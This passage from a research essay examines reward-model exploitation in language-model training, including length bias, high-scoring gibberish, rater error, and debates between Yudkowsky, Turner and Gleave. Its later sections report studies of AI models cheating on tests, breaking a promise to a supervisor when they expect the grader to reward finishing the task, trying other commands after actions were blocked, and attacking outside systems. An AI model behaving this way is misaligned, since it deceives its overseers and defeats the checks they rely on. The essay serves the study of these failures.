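Subtracting the curve cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. But among answers to the same prompt, all three Skywork models went from tending to score longer answers higher to tending to score shorter ones higher. The two results can differ because some prompts call for longer answers and also receive higher scores. A fix fitted to the whole set removes that difference between prompts by penalizing length everywhere. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so the penalty gives it a new bias towards shorter answers.

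Removing the direction moved all five correlations towards zero and improved the chosen answers for four reward models. The other model had no preference for long answers to begin with. These results count against the classical prediction. However, choosing among 64 answers is a search of only about 3 nats, and the re-test did not measure other biases.

### Retraining on the answers that fooled the reward model

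In the cauldron thought experiments, a designer writes each new rule by hand and has to foresee the next failure. A reward model learns from examples, so developers can show raters the answers that exploited it and train it on the raters' judgments. The raters need to recognize a bad answer, but nobody has to predict it or describe what is wrong with it.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, prompted a long debate about how much patching helps. Gleave argued that specially designed inputs can fool every current machine learning system, including systems much better than people at their task. In his main example, he and his co-workers trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won 97% of its games against KataGo.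 RLHF directly rewards a policy for finding weaknesses of this kind in its reward model.

One critic replied that a weak reward model only increases the number of labels needed, as long as developers keep collecting human comparisons during training. When the policy finds an exploit, raters mark down the resulting answers, and retraining removes the advantage. The reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, not about every possible text, and each round of labels allows a little more optimization before the next. The critic added that larger models seem to need fewer labels, so the problem should shrink.

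Gleave largely accepted this for ordinary RLHF. He thought that if retraining never caught up, the policy would move from one exploit to another and be useless but probably not dangerous. This is a mild form of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. His main remaining doubt was about how many labels retraining would need. The number might grow in proportion to the task's difficulty if the reward model generalizes well from each correction, but exponentially if raters have to correct most exploits individually. If it grows exponentially, developers might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human verdicts.

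Whether a patch works probably depends on the kind of exploit. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with bold type showed that a small number of comparisons can have a large effect on a simple feature, so a similar number with the opposite preference might well remove such a bias. Gibberish is harder to patch because so many nonsense strings could outscore a good answer. Labels would help only if the reward model learned from a few of these strings to reject the rest. One could test this by training the model to reject the strings that a search finds, repeating the search, and counting the rounds until the search fails.

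Gleave and his critic also disagreed about timing. Gleave expected that training models to outperform people would take much more reinforcement learning, and that labels would arrive too slowly because developers collect as few as they can. The critic thought commercial pressure would solve this problem, since a hacked reward model makes a worse product. The goblin case partly supports both views, because OpenAI removed the reward responsible, but too late for GPT-5.5.

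Gleave also worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might have a lasting effect on the policy. Later corrections could remove the behaviour or could teach the policy to hide it better. He proposed that whenever raters find an exploit, developers return the policy to an earlier checkpoint, update the reward model and train again from there, so that the policy keeps nothing it learned from the faulty reward. This would take more computation and more labels, and he suggested that the extra amount needed could measure how serious the weakness is.

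### A reward that changes with the policy

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) directly compared fixed and updated rewards and found that updating could stop length inflation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, in this case 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults or children. The policy's reward was log D, where D is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer came from this expert set.

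The classifier scores each answer using only eight numbers: its length, another language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, and the proportions of several topics in it. The exploit is therefore visible before training starts. The adult version adds 2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ² to the log-odds that an answer is an expert's, and the child version adds 3.75ℓ + 0.88ℓ², where ℓ is the answer's length in units of 2,048 tokens. Both expressions keep rising as the answer gets longer. Unless terms that combine length with other features offset this, the highest score is at the maximum length, far beyond the expert average of 532 tokens.

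Wiliński and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the expert answers, then trained it against the classifier. When they kept the classifier fixed, average length rose from 574 tokens to 1,480. By the formulas above, that increase alone multiplies the odds of passing for an expert by about 11 in the adult version and 8 in the child version. By the end, a randomly chosen expert answer outscored a randomly chosen policy answer only 7.6% of the time. When they kept refitting the classifier to tell the policy's recent answers from the expert ones, length stayed near 648 tokens and the expert answer scored higher in about 54% of such comparisons.

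Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original Qwen model. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the trained policy won.

| Starting point | Length in the reward? | Fixed reward | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on expert answers | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned on expert answers | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
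| Original model | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone had a win rate of 79.0%, so training against the fixed reward that included length undid most of the earlier improvement, while training against the updated reward added to it. Deleting length from the reward worked about as well as updating it, and much better when training started from the original model (83.2% against 72.1%). This crude patch stopped the exploit, and there is no sign in the win rates that a worse exploit replaced it.

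A reward with seven remaining inputs leaves little room for another exploit, so this is weak evidence about a large neural network that reads the whole text. With the updated reward, the distance between the policy's answers and the expert answers across all eight features also increased in the runs that began with fine-tuning, even though length stayed under control and the win rate rose.

The updates also needed no new human judgements. Wiliński and colleagues already had the expert answers, and the classifier treated everything the policy wrote as an example of the other class. That avoids the cost of labels that Gleave and his critic argued about, but it penalizes an answer for differing from the expert's, whether it is better or worse. Human raters comparing answers could recognize an improvement, but developers would have to pay for their time.

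### Ensembles and adversarial training

Another approach is to score each answer with an ensemble of several reward models, which is harder to exploit than a single model. If one of five models overrates a string by 26 points and the others score it correctly, the average is still 5.2 points too high, but taking the lowest score removes the error. Neither method helps when all five make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

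Gleave's essay urges caution about ensembles because an input that fools one model often fools others, and because an optimizer can combine inputs that each fool a different model. The gibberish searches described earlier succeeded against two reward models, but each search targeted only one, so they don't show whether a single string could fool both. A search that tried to raise the lower of the two scores would show how much protection a second reward model adds.

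Adversarial training means finding inputs that fool a model and adding them, correctly labelled, to its training data. For a reward model, this means finding exploits before the policy does. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) reports that language models became clearly more robust with size when trained this way, but improved little when trained only on ordinary examples. Making reward models larger may therefore not be enough to make them hard to fool. The results are only a rough guide to reward models, because they concern classifiers and attacks such as adding a few tokens to a spam email, which is a much narrower search than reinforcement learning over whole answers.

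### Errors that raters share

All of these repairs depend on raters giving the right labels. Retraining can remove extrapolation error, because raters who see gibberish will reject it, but it cannot remove learned rater bias, because the same people would make the same mistake in new comparisons. An ensemble trained on their choices would share the bias. For example, more thumbs-up data from flattered users would not have corrected the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

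The critic in the exchange with Gleave recognized this limit, since his argument requires that the policy cannot fool the labelers. Wen and colleagues' study of misleading answers suggests that labels can get worse when developers need them most. The evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7% after training. If the errors were independent, the number of labels needed for a reliable verdict would be proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, so the trained policy's programs would need about 19 times as many labels as the earlier ones.

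If labellers make independent errors but are right more often than not, collecting enough labels will correct for the errors. When they are wrong more than half the time, as in one of the flawed reading experiments, a majority vote tends towards the wrong verdict, and training the reward model on more labels reinforces it. Developers would then have to change how people judge, for example by giving them more time, the full source text or better tests to run.

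## Where the comparison fails

The four tests check whether an exploit has the structure Yudkowsky described, but they leave out three other features his examples share. A function that measures water is always right about the amount, while a reward model can score text wrongly. His agents choose plans because the plans score highly, but a policy may contain no representation of any score. The plans in his examples also flood rooms or use up galaxies, whereas a policy that exploits a reward model only produces text.

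### A wrong score or a strange maximum

In the crudest version of the cauldron example, the scoring function works correctly, but the designer chose the wrong quantity to score. A reward model can also fail to predict what human raters prefer. When the Llama-based Skywork model scored gibberish 26 points above GPT-5's answers, it wrongly predicted that people would prefer the gibberish. A sceptic can call this a prediction error and reserve "edge instantiation" for goals whose maximum is strange even when the scoring is accurate.

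The difference matters because retraining on raters' verdicts can correct a reward model's false prediction, but measuring the water more accurately would not prevent the flood.

But Yudkowsky's examples fall on both sides of this line. The people who labelled the smiles would not have accepted a molecular smiley face, so a network that classified it as a smile would be wrong in the same way as the Skywork model. His definition also covers goals that people try to teach, and during training the reward model's output is the goal, whether or not it predicts raters correctly. Requiring the score to be correct would therefore exclude the gibberish, but also the standard example of edge instantiation.

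The objection is stronger when limited to isolated errors. One reward model, for example, gave its highest score to "Sports bra" as the greatest thing of all. An isolated error like this gives no reason to expect high scores to cluster at extremes.

### Errors that an accurate reward model learns

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments applies even to reward models that predict raters perfectly. It is point 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and the LessWrong dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes it in full. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings must therefore predict the errors too, and will give higher scores to whatever causes them. A better learner would not solve this, because the errors are in the raters. He concludes that a machine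 that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rewards people assign would kill them.

The argument depends on the errors being systematic. Suppose raters choose the worse answer in 30% of comparisons, at random. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores the better answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. With enough comparisons, the reward model still ranks the answers correctly, and the policy has nothing to exploit. Now suppose the same number of errors all occur in the 40% of comparisons where the worse answer sounds more confident. Raters are wrong in 75% of those comparisons, and a reward model that accurately fits their choices will score the worse answer higher by 1.1 points.

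Confusing means with ends is one source of regular errors. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe that reward functions, whether learned or written by hand, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A rater who wants to understand a subject may have found that detailed answers usually help. If the rater then rewards detail itself, a policy can supply detail without explaining anything. This could be why ChatGPT's trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

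One writer in the dialogue gives the example of a theme park, where queues might take up 95% of the day but only about 30% of the memory of it afterwards. Ratings collected at the exit would therefore predictably understate the waiting. A park run to maximize those ratings would have more reason to add a ride than to shorten the queues.

The other writer accepts that ratings are biased but asks why this should be lethal. A reward model that is slightly off in a known direction might lose some value without causing a disaster. The same question applies to language models, since many of their exploits start from slight biases.

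### How large an error has to be

The answer in the dialogue is that Goodhart's law is about "generalization, not approximation". The damage comes from regions where the score is far from the truth, so a score that is roughly right everywhere does little harm.

A short proof shows why. Let f(x) be the true value of an option and a(x) its score, and suppose the two never differ by more than C. If y is the option with the highest score and z is the best option, then

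f(y) ≥ a(y) − C ≥ a(z) − C ≥ f(z) − 2C.

Choosing the highest score therefore loses at most 2C, however wide the search. A wider search can keep making answers worse only if it keeps reaching options with larger errors. The Skywork model's errors are large. If raters would prefer GPT-5's answers to gibberish that scores 26 points higher, at least one of the two scores must be wrong by more than 13 points.

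The sceptical writer objects that Goodhart's law often applies to familiar options. At 20, this writer tried to read as many pages a day as possible and drifted towards lighter books. Easy novels are not strange options, so the example shows that a measure can be badly wrong about ordinary ones. It doesn't contradict the proof, because the page count greatly overrated easy novels and so was never accurate everywhere.

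Length inflation is similar. Each sentence of padding is ordinary text and may add only a small error, but the errors add up. If a reward model overrates every such sentence by 0.05 points, ten of them add half a point and a hundred add five. The size of C then depends on how long an answer can get. A fixed bonus for using some bold type would be much less dangerous, because adding more bold type would not increase it.

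Even a small C offers less protection than one might infer from the proof, because reward points don't measure the harm an error does. If the reward model overrates a false answer about a drug interaction by one point, the error is small on the model's scale but could seriously harm a patient.

The sceptic's most hopeful argument is that a great deal of data might remove the dangerous errors. A learner given a trillion examples of happy people might still get happiness wrong, but perhaps only in ways that don't matter. It might rate people as better off if they became computer emulations, which the sceptic could accept. It would be horrifying if it rated figures that acted as if they were having fun, but weren't conscious, above real people. The sceptic suggests that enough examples might pin down every dimension on which an error would be horrifying, which would achieve through data what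 Yudkowsky hoped to get from a goal that covers everything people care about.

The Skywork result suggests that the variety of comparisons matters more here than their number. Fluent answers differ in length, tone and accuracy, but all are in recognizable language. Collecting more comparisons between them would not directly teach a reward model how to score text that isn't in recognizable language, just as more photographs of ordinary faces would not settle whether a molecular face counts as a face.

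Applied strictly, the objection about faulty scores would exclude the gibberish, "Sports bra" and the part of the penalty on hedging that goes beyond what raters expressed. It would keep the exploits that come from raters, including requested hedges, flattery, persuasive falsehoods and some of the growth in length. That would be odd, because it would exclude the exploit with the best evidence of an extreme maximum and keep ones whose answers look ordinary. The smiley-face example is a good reason to apply the objection less strictly, so that it excludes only isolated accidents.

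### Habits without a goal

Yudkowsky's agents consider possible plans and pick the one with the highest score. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task. An agent can earn a lot of reward without meeting that definition.

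He argues from the premise that a reward during training makes the behaviour that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing what its camera sees, so the reward strengthens responses such as grabbing rubbish in view. If the robot later works out that the button produces reward, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button.

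Turner argues that selecting for reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for passing on genes and people do not generally make that their aim. Selection also can't distinguish reward from whatever accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for earning reward.

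Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, but these theorems assume very thorough exploration. Turner points out that a person whose brain met their conditions would inevitably cross the world for cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. A real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Similarly, a policy that starts out producing fluent text is unlikely to try the gibberish that would earn it the most reward.

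Turner limits these claims to methods that adjust a policy directly from its rewards, such as Proximal Policy Optimization. They are weaker for systems that plan, because those systems do compare options by their score. A chess program, for example, looks several moves ahead and picks the move with the highest estimated value.

This account explains many exploits better than the classical picture does. A policy can pad its answers because it has learned to add another sentence, without representing the reward model. A habit can also continue where it earns no reward, as the goblin habit did outside the Nerdy personality. Turner's argument doesn't imply that exploits should be rare, since training reinforces behaviour that earns reward whether or not it was intended.

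Turner separately argues against building agents whose aim is to satisfy a grader. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". Suppose an agent cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks a plan will produce. It gains from any plan that makes the person overestimate. The more successfully its designers give it this aim, the harder it looks for errors in the person's judgement. Turner thinks developers should instead train agents that want the diamonds themselves, because such agents would have no reason to look for plans that only seem to produce them.

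If he is right, the extreme maximum of a reward model matters less than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. A flawed reward model could still be useful for training, as long as its flaws don't do too much damage on the answers the policy actually writes. The high-scoring gibberish would be a serious problem only for a system that searched for it.

### Where search still happens

Some systems do search for high-scoring answers, as the classical agent does. Best-of-n does so on a small scale, although the language model that writes the candidates is not such an agent. The token-swapping optimizer that Christian and colleagues used also searches this way. The gibberish came from reinforcement learning, so the policy that wrote it may not have represented its reward. But the scores show what the Skywork model rewards, regardless of how the strings were found.

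Turner's argument about selection is also somewhat weaker when raters make mistakes. He is right that training can't distinguish reward from the things that usually accompany it as long as they occur together. But one writer in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* points out that, during training, ratings sometimes diverge from what they are meant to measure. When they do, an AI that pursues high ratings gets more reward than one that pursues the real aim.

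Suppose raters misjudge 10% of the training questions. On those questions, a policy that always aims for the truth loses reward that a policy aiming for approval would get. A policy that has learned to sound sure might also get much of that reward, and sounding sure is probably easier to learn than predicting what raters will think. Rater error can therefore lead training to favour something other than the truth, but it doesn't determine whether the policy acquires a habit, such as sounding sure, or a goal, such as approval.

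The sceptical writer in the dialogue says an AI can safely generalize from corrections only up to a point. An AI corrected for stabbing people should learn to respect people's bodies in general, not just to avoid knives with pine handles. But if it generalizes further, it may learn that all the corrections came from raters and aim for whatever the raters would score highly. The writer hopes that simple lessons such as not hurting people come first and keep their influence. Turner similarly expects an agent to settle on valuing something that accompanied reward in the past before it could come to value reward itself.

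In his point about raters, Yudkowsky describes what would happen if a machine maximized the rewards people assign. He does not claim that training would produce such a machine. According to one of the dialogue's writers, he thinks the AI would more likely end up with some alien goal. He and Turner can therefore agree that trained agents will not usually pursue their reward, and still disagree about how dangerous the agents' actual goals would be.

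### Models that act on beliefs about a grader

Whether training ever produces a policy that responds to its grader is partly an empirical question. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, notes that the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments. An experiment has since produced relevant evidence, though on coding tasks rather than chat.

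Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured the effect on its behaviour. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, where an automated OpenAI grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents never showed a model acting on the preferences, so that neither copy could simply imitate what it read.

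Let f be a coding style. The measure is the difference

rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the preferences are reversed.

A positive value means that the model favors the grader's preference. The researchers included a second party because models that learned only one party's preference tended to infer that others shared it. To check the measure, they trained three models, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party each time on short Python tasks.

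They then tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader tended to grow as training continued, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, which it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. The last column, calculated from these rates, is the odds of breaking the promise under the first belief divided by the odds under the second.

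| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Most of its dishonesty disappeared when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task.

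This comes closer to Turner's definition than an ordinary exploit does, because in the honesty condition the model gave up the task to do what it thought the grader would reward. It isn't a clean test of his claim, since the model may also have had some inclination to keep promises. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does, asking how far beliefs about the grader affect behaviour rather than whether reward is the model's main aim.

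The result also bears on a worry in the dialogue. An AI that understood its training might avoid seizing its raters in a simulation because the real raters would mark it down, then seize them after release because they could no longer object. Its good behaviour during training would then be evidence only of what it believed about its graders. The o3 checkpoints did nothing so extreme, but the late checkpoint's honesty did depend on what it believed the grader rewarded.

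Other evidence suggests that models can represent their graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so at least some of that reward seems to have depended on the representation. Turner acknowledged in his essay that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model's training text probably included a good deal about graders and rewards, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about them that would never arise in a robot learning to tidy a room.

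None of this shows that chat models pad their answers or flatter users because they are thinking about a reward model. Højmark and colleagues tested coding tasks and limit their claims to the kinds of task they measured. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a model can exploit a reward through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the reward.

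If edge instantiation requires an agent that chooses an extreme because it scores highly, there is no good evidence that padding, stock hedges, pet words or heavy formatting qualify. The odd answers found by best-of-n would still qualify, because the system selected them by score. The gibberish is still evidence about where a reward model's high scores lie. Persuasive falsehoods are harder to classify, since a policy could produce them through a habit of arguing smoothly or by predicting what a reader will believe, and the experiments on them don't distinguish the two.

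### Answers and actions

The extremes in Yudkowsky's examples do damage because the machines can affect everything around them. Russell's argument applies to variables that the optimizer can change, and a chat policy can change only the words in its answer. The number of possible answers is enormous, but even the worst one ends by the token limit. The gibberish that received high scores from the Skywork model did no physical damage and used no more computing power than a sensible answer of the same length.

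A chat policy trained for high ratings has none of the options that the dialogue on biased ratings describes for a machine that can act. If that machine's learned goal depends on what a few cameras show at particular times, it might arrange those scenes perfectly and use the rest of the universe for whatever helps. If the goal depends on the physical raters, the machine might lock them into mechanical suits that keep pressing the thumbs-up button. If the goal depends on the recorded ratings, the machine might take over the software and fill the database with approving ratings.

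Text can still affect the world through its readers, as the research on persuasive falsehoods shows. The sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, encouraged people to act impulsively. But an ordinary reward model scores an answer before any user has acted on it, so training does not directly reward the policy for pushing users' behavior to an extreme. The thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training comes closer to the classical case, because it measures how real users responded. Users' moods and beliefs can affect that reward, and the policy can influence both.

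Yudkowsky does not require an extreme solution to have extreme consequences. He notes that some solutions can be technically correct and very unlike what anyone wanted without affecting much else. The gibberish fits that description, so it can still count as edge instantiation even though it is harmless. But it is limited evidence about machines that can act, because producing a useless answer doesn't show that a system would do anything destructive.

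The best reply is that developers now train language models as agents, which can run programs and use the internet to complete graded tasks. Rogero (2026) treats these agents and chat models as parts of one progression in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The progression begins with simple systems that found loopholes by accident, such as a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. The goblins come next, as the product of a more complex feedback loop. Later examples include models that deliberately cheat on tests and OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

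The later cases resemble the cauldron more than the goblins do. An agent that has to pass a test has a limited goal, like filling the cauldron to a certain level, and its score doesn't depend on most of what it might do along the way. Whether it leaves other people's systems alone is one of Russell's unconstrained variables. Attempts to prevent cheating have also turned out much as they do in the thought experiment. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands after developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In tests by the evaluation organization METR in 2025, a model given one prompt cheated 80% of the time. Asking the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%, and telling it not to reward hack lowered the rate only to 70%.

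Putting all these cases on one scale can hide differences between them. Rogero uses "reward hacking" for any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores well, which covers both a stray goblin and an attack on a company. Edge instantiation is also a claim about where the highest score should lie, and the goblins provide no evidence for that claim. More capable models also don't always cheat more often. Of the studies in the report, one found that they generally did except among GPT models, another found the same except among Claude models, and a third found less cheating in more capable models. The evidence that exploits become more sophisticated is stronger than the evidence that they become more frequent.

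The graders also differ. Most of these agents exploited coded tests or looked for hidden answers, which doesn't require a reward model to misjudge anything. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained an Anthropic model on 80 task environments known to be exploitable, and it became willing to take harmful actions in simulations for a higher score. This is good evidence that optimizing a flawed score can affect more than text, but it concerns reward hacking in general and doesn't identify learned reward models as a cause.

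If edge instantiation had to involve large effects on the world, length inflation, stock hedges, pet words, formatting and gibberish would not count. Flattery and persuasive falsehoods would be borderline, because they work by changing what people believe or do. Yudkowsky's definition does not require large effects, so all of these still count, though the objection makes them weaker evidence for his forecasts. Developers could also use a learned reward model to judge an agent's actions instead of its answers. It would then be worth repeating the search for gibberish in a sealed simulation, using sequences of actions instead of tokens, to see what behaviour scored highest.
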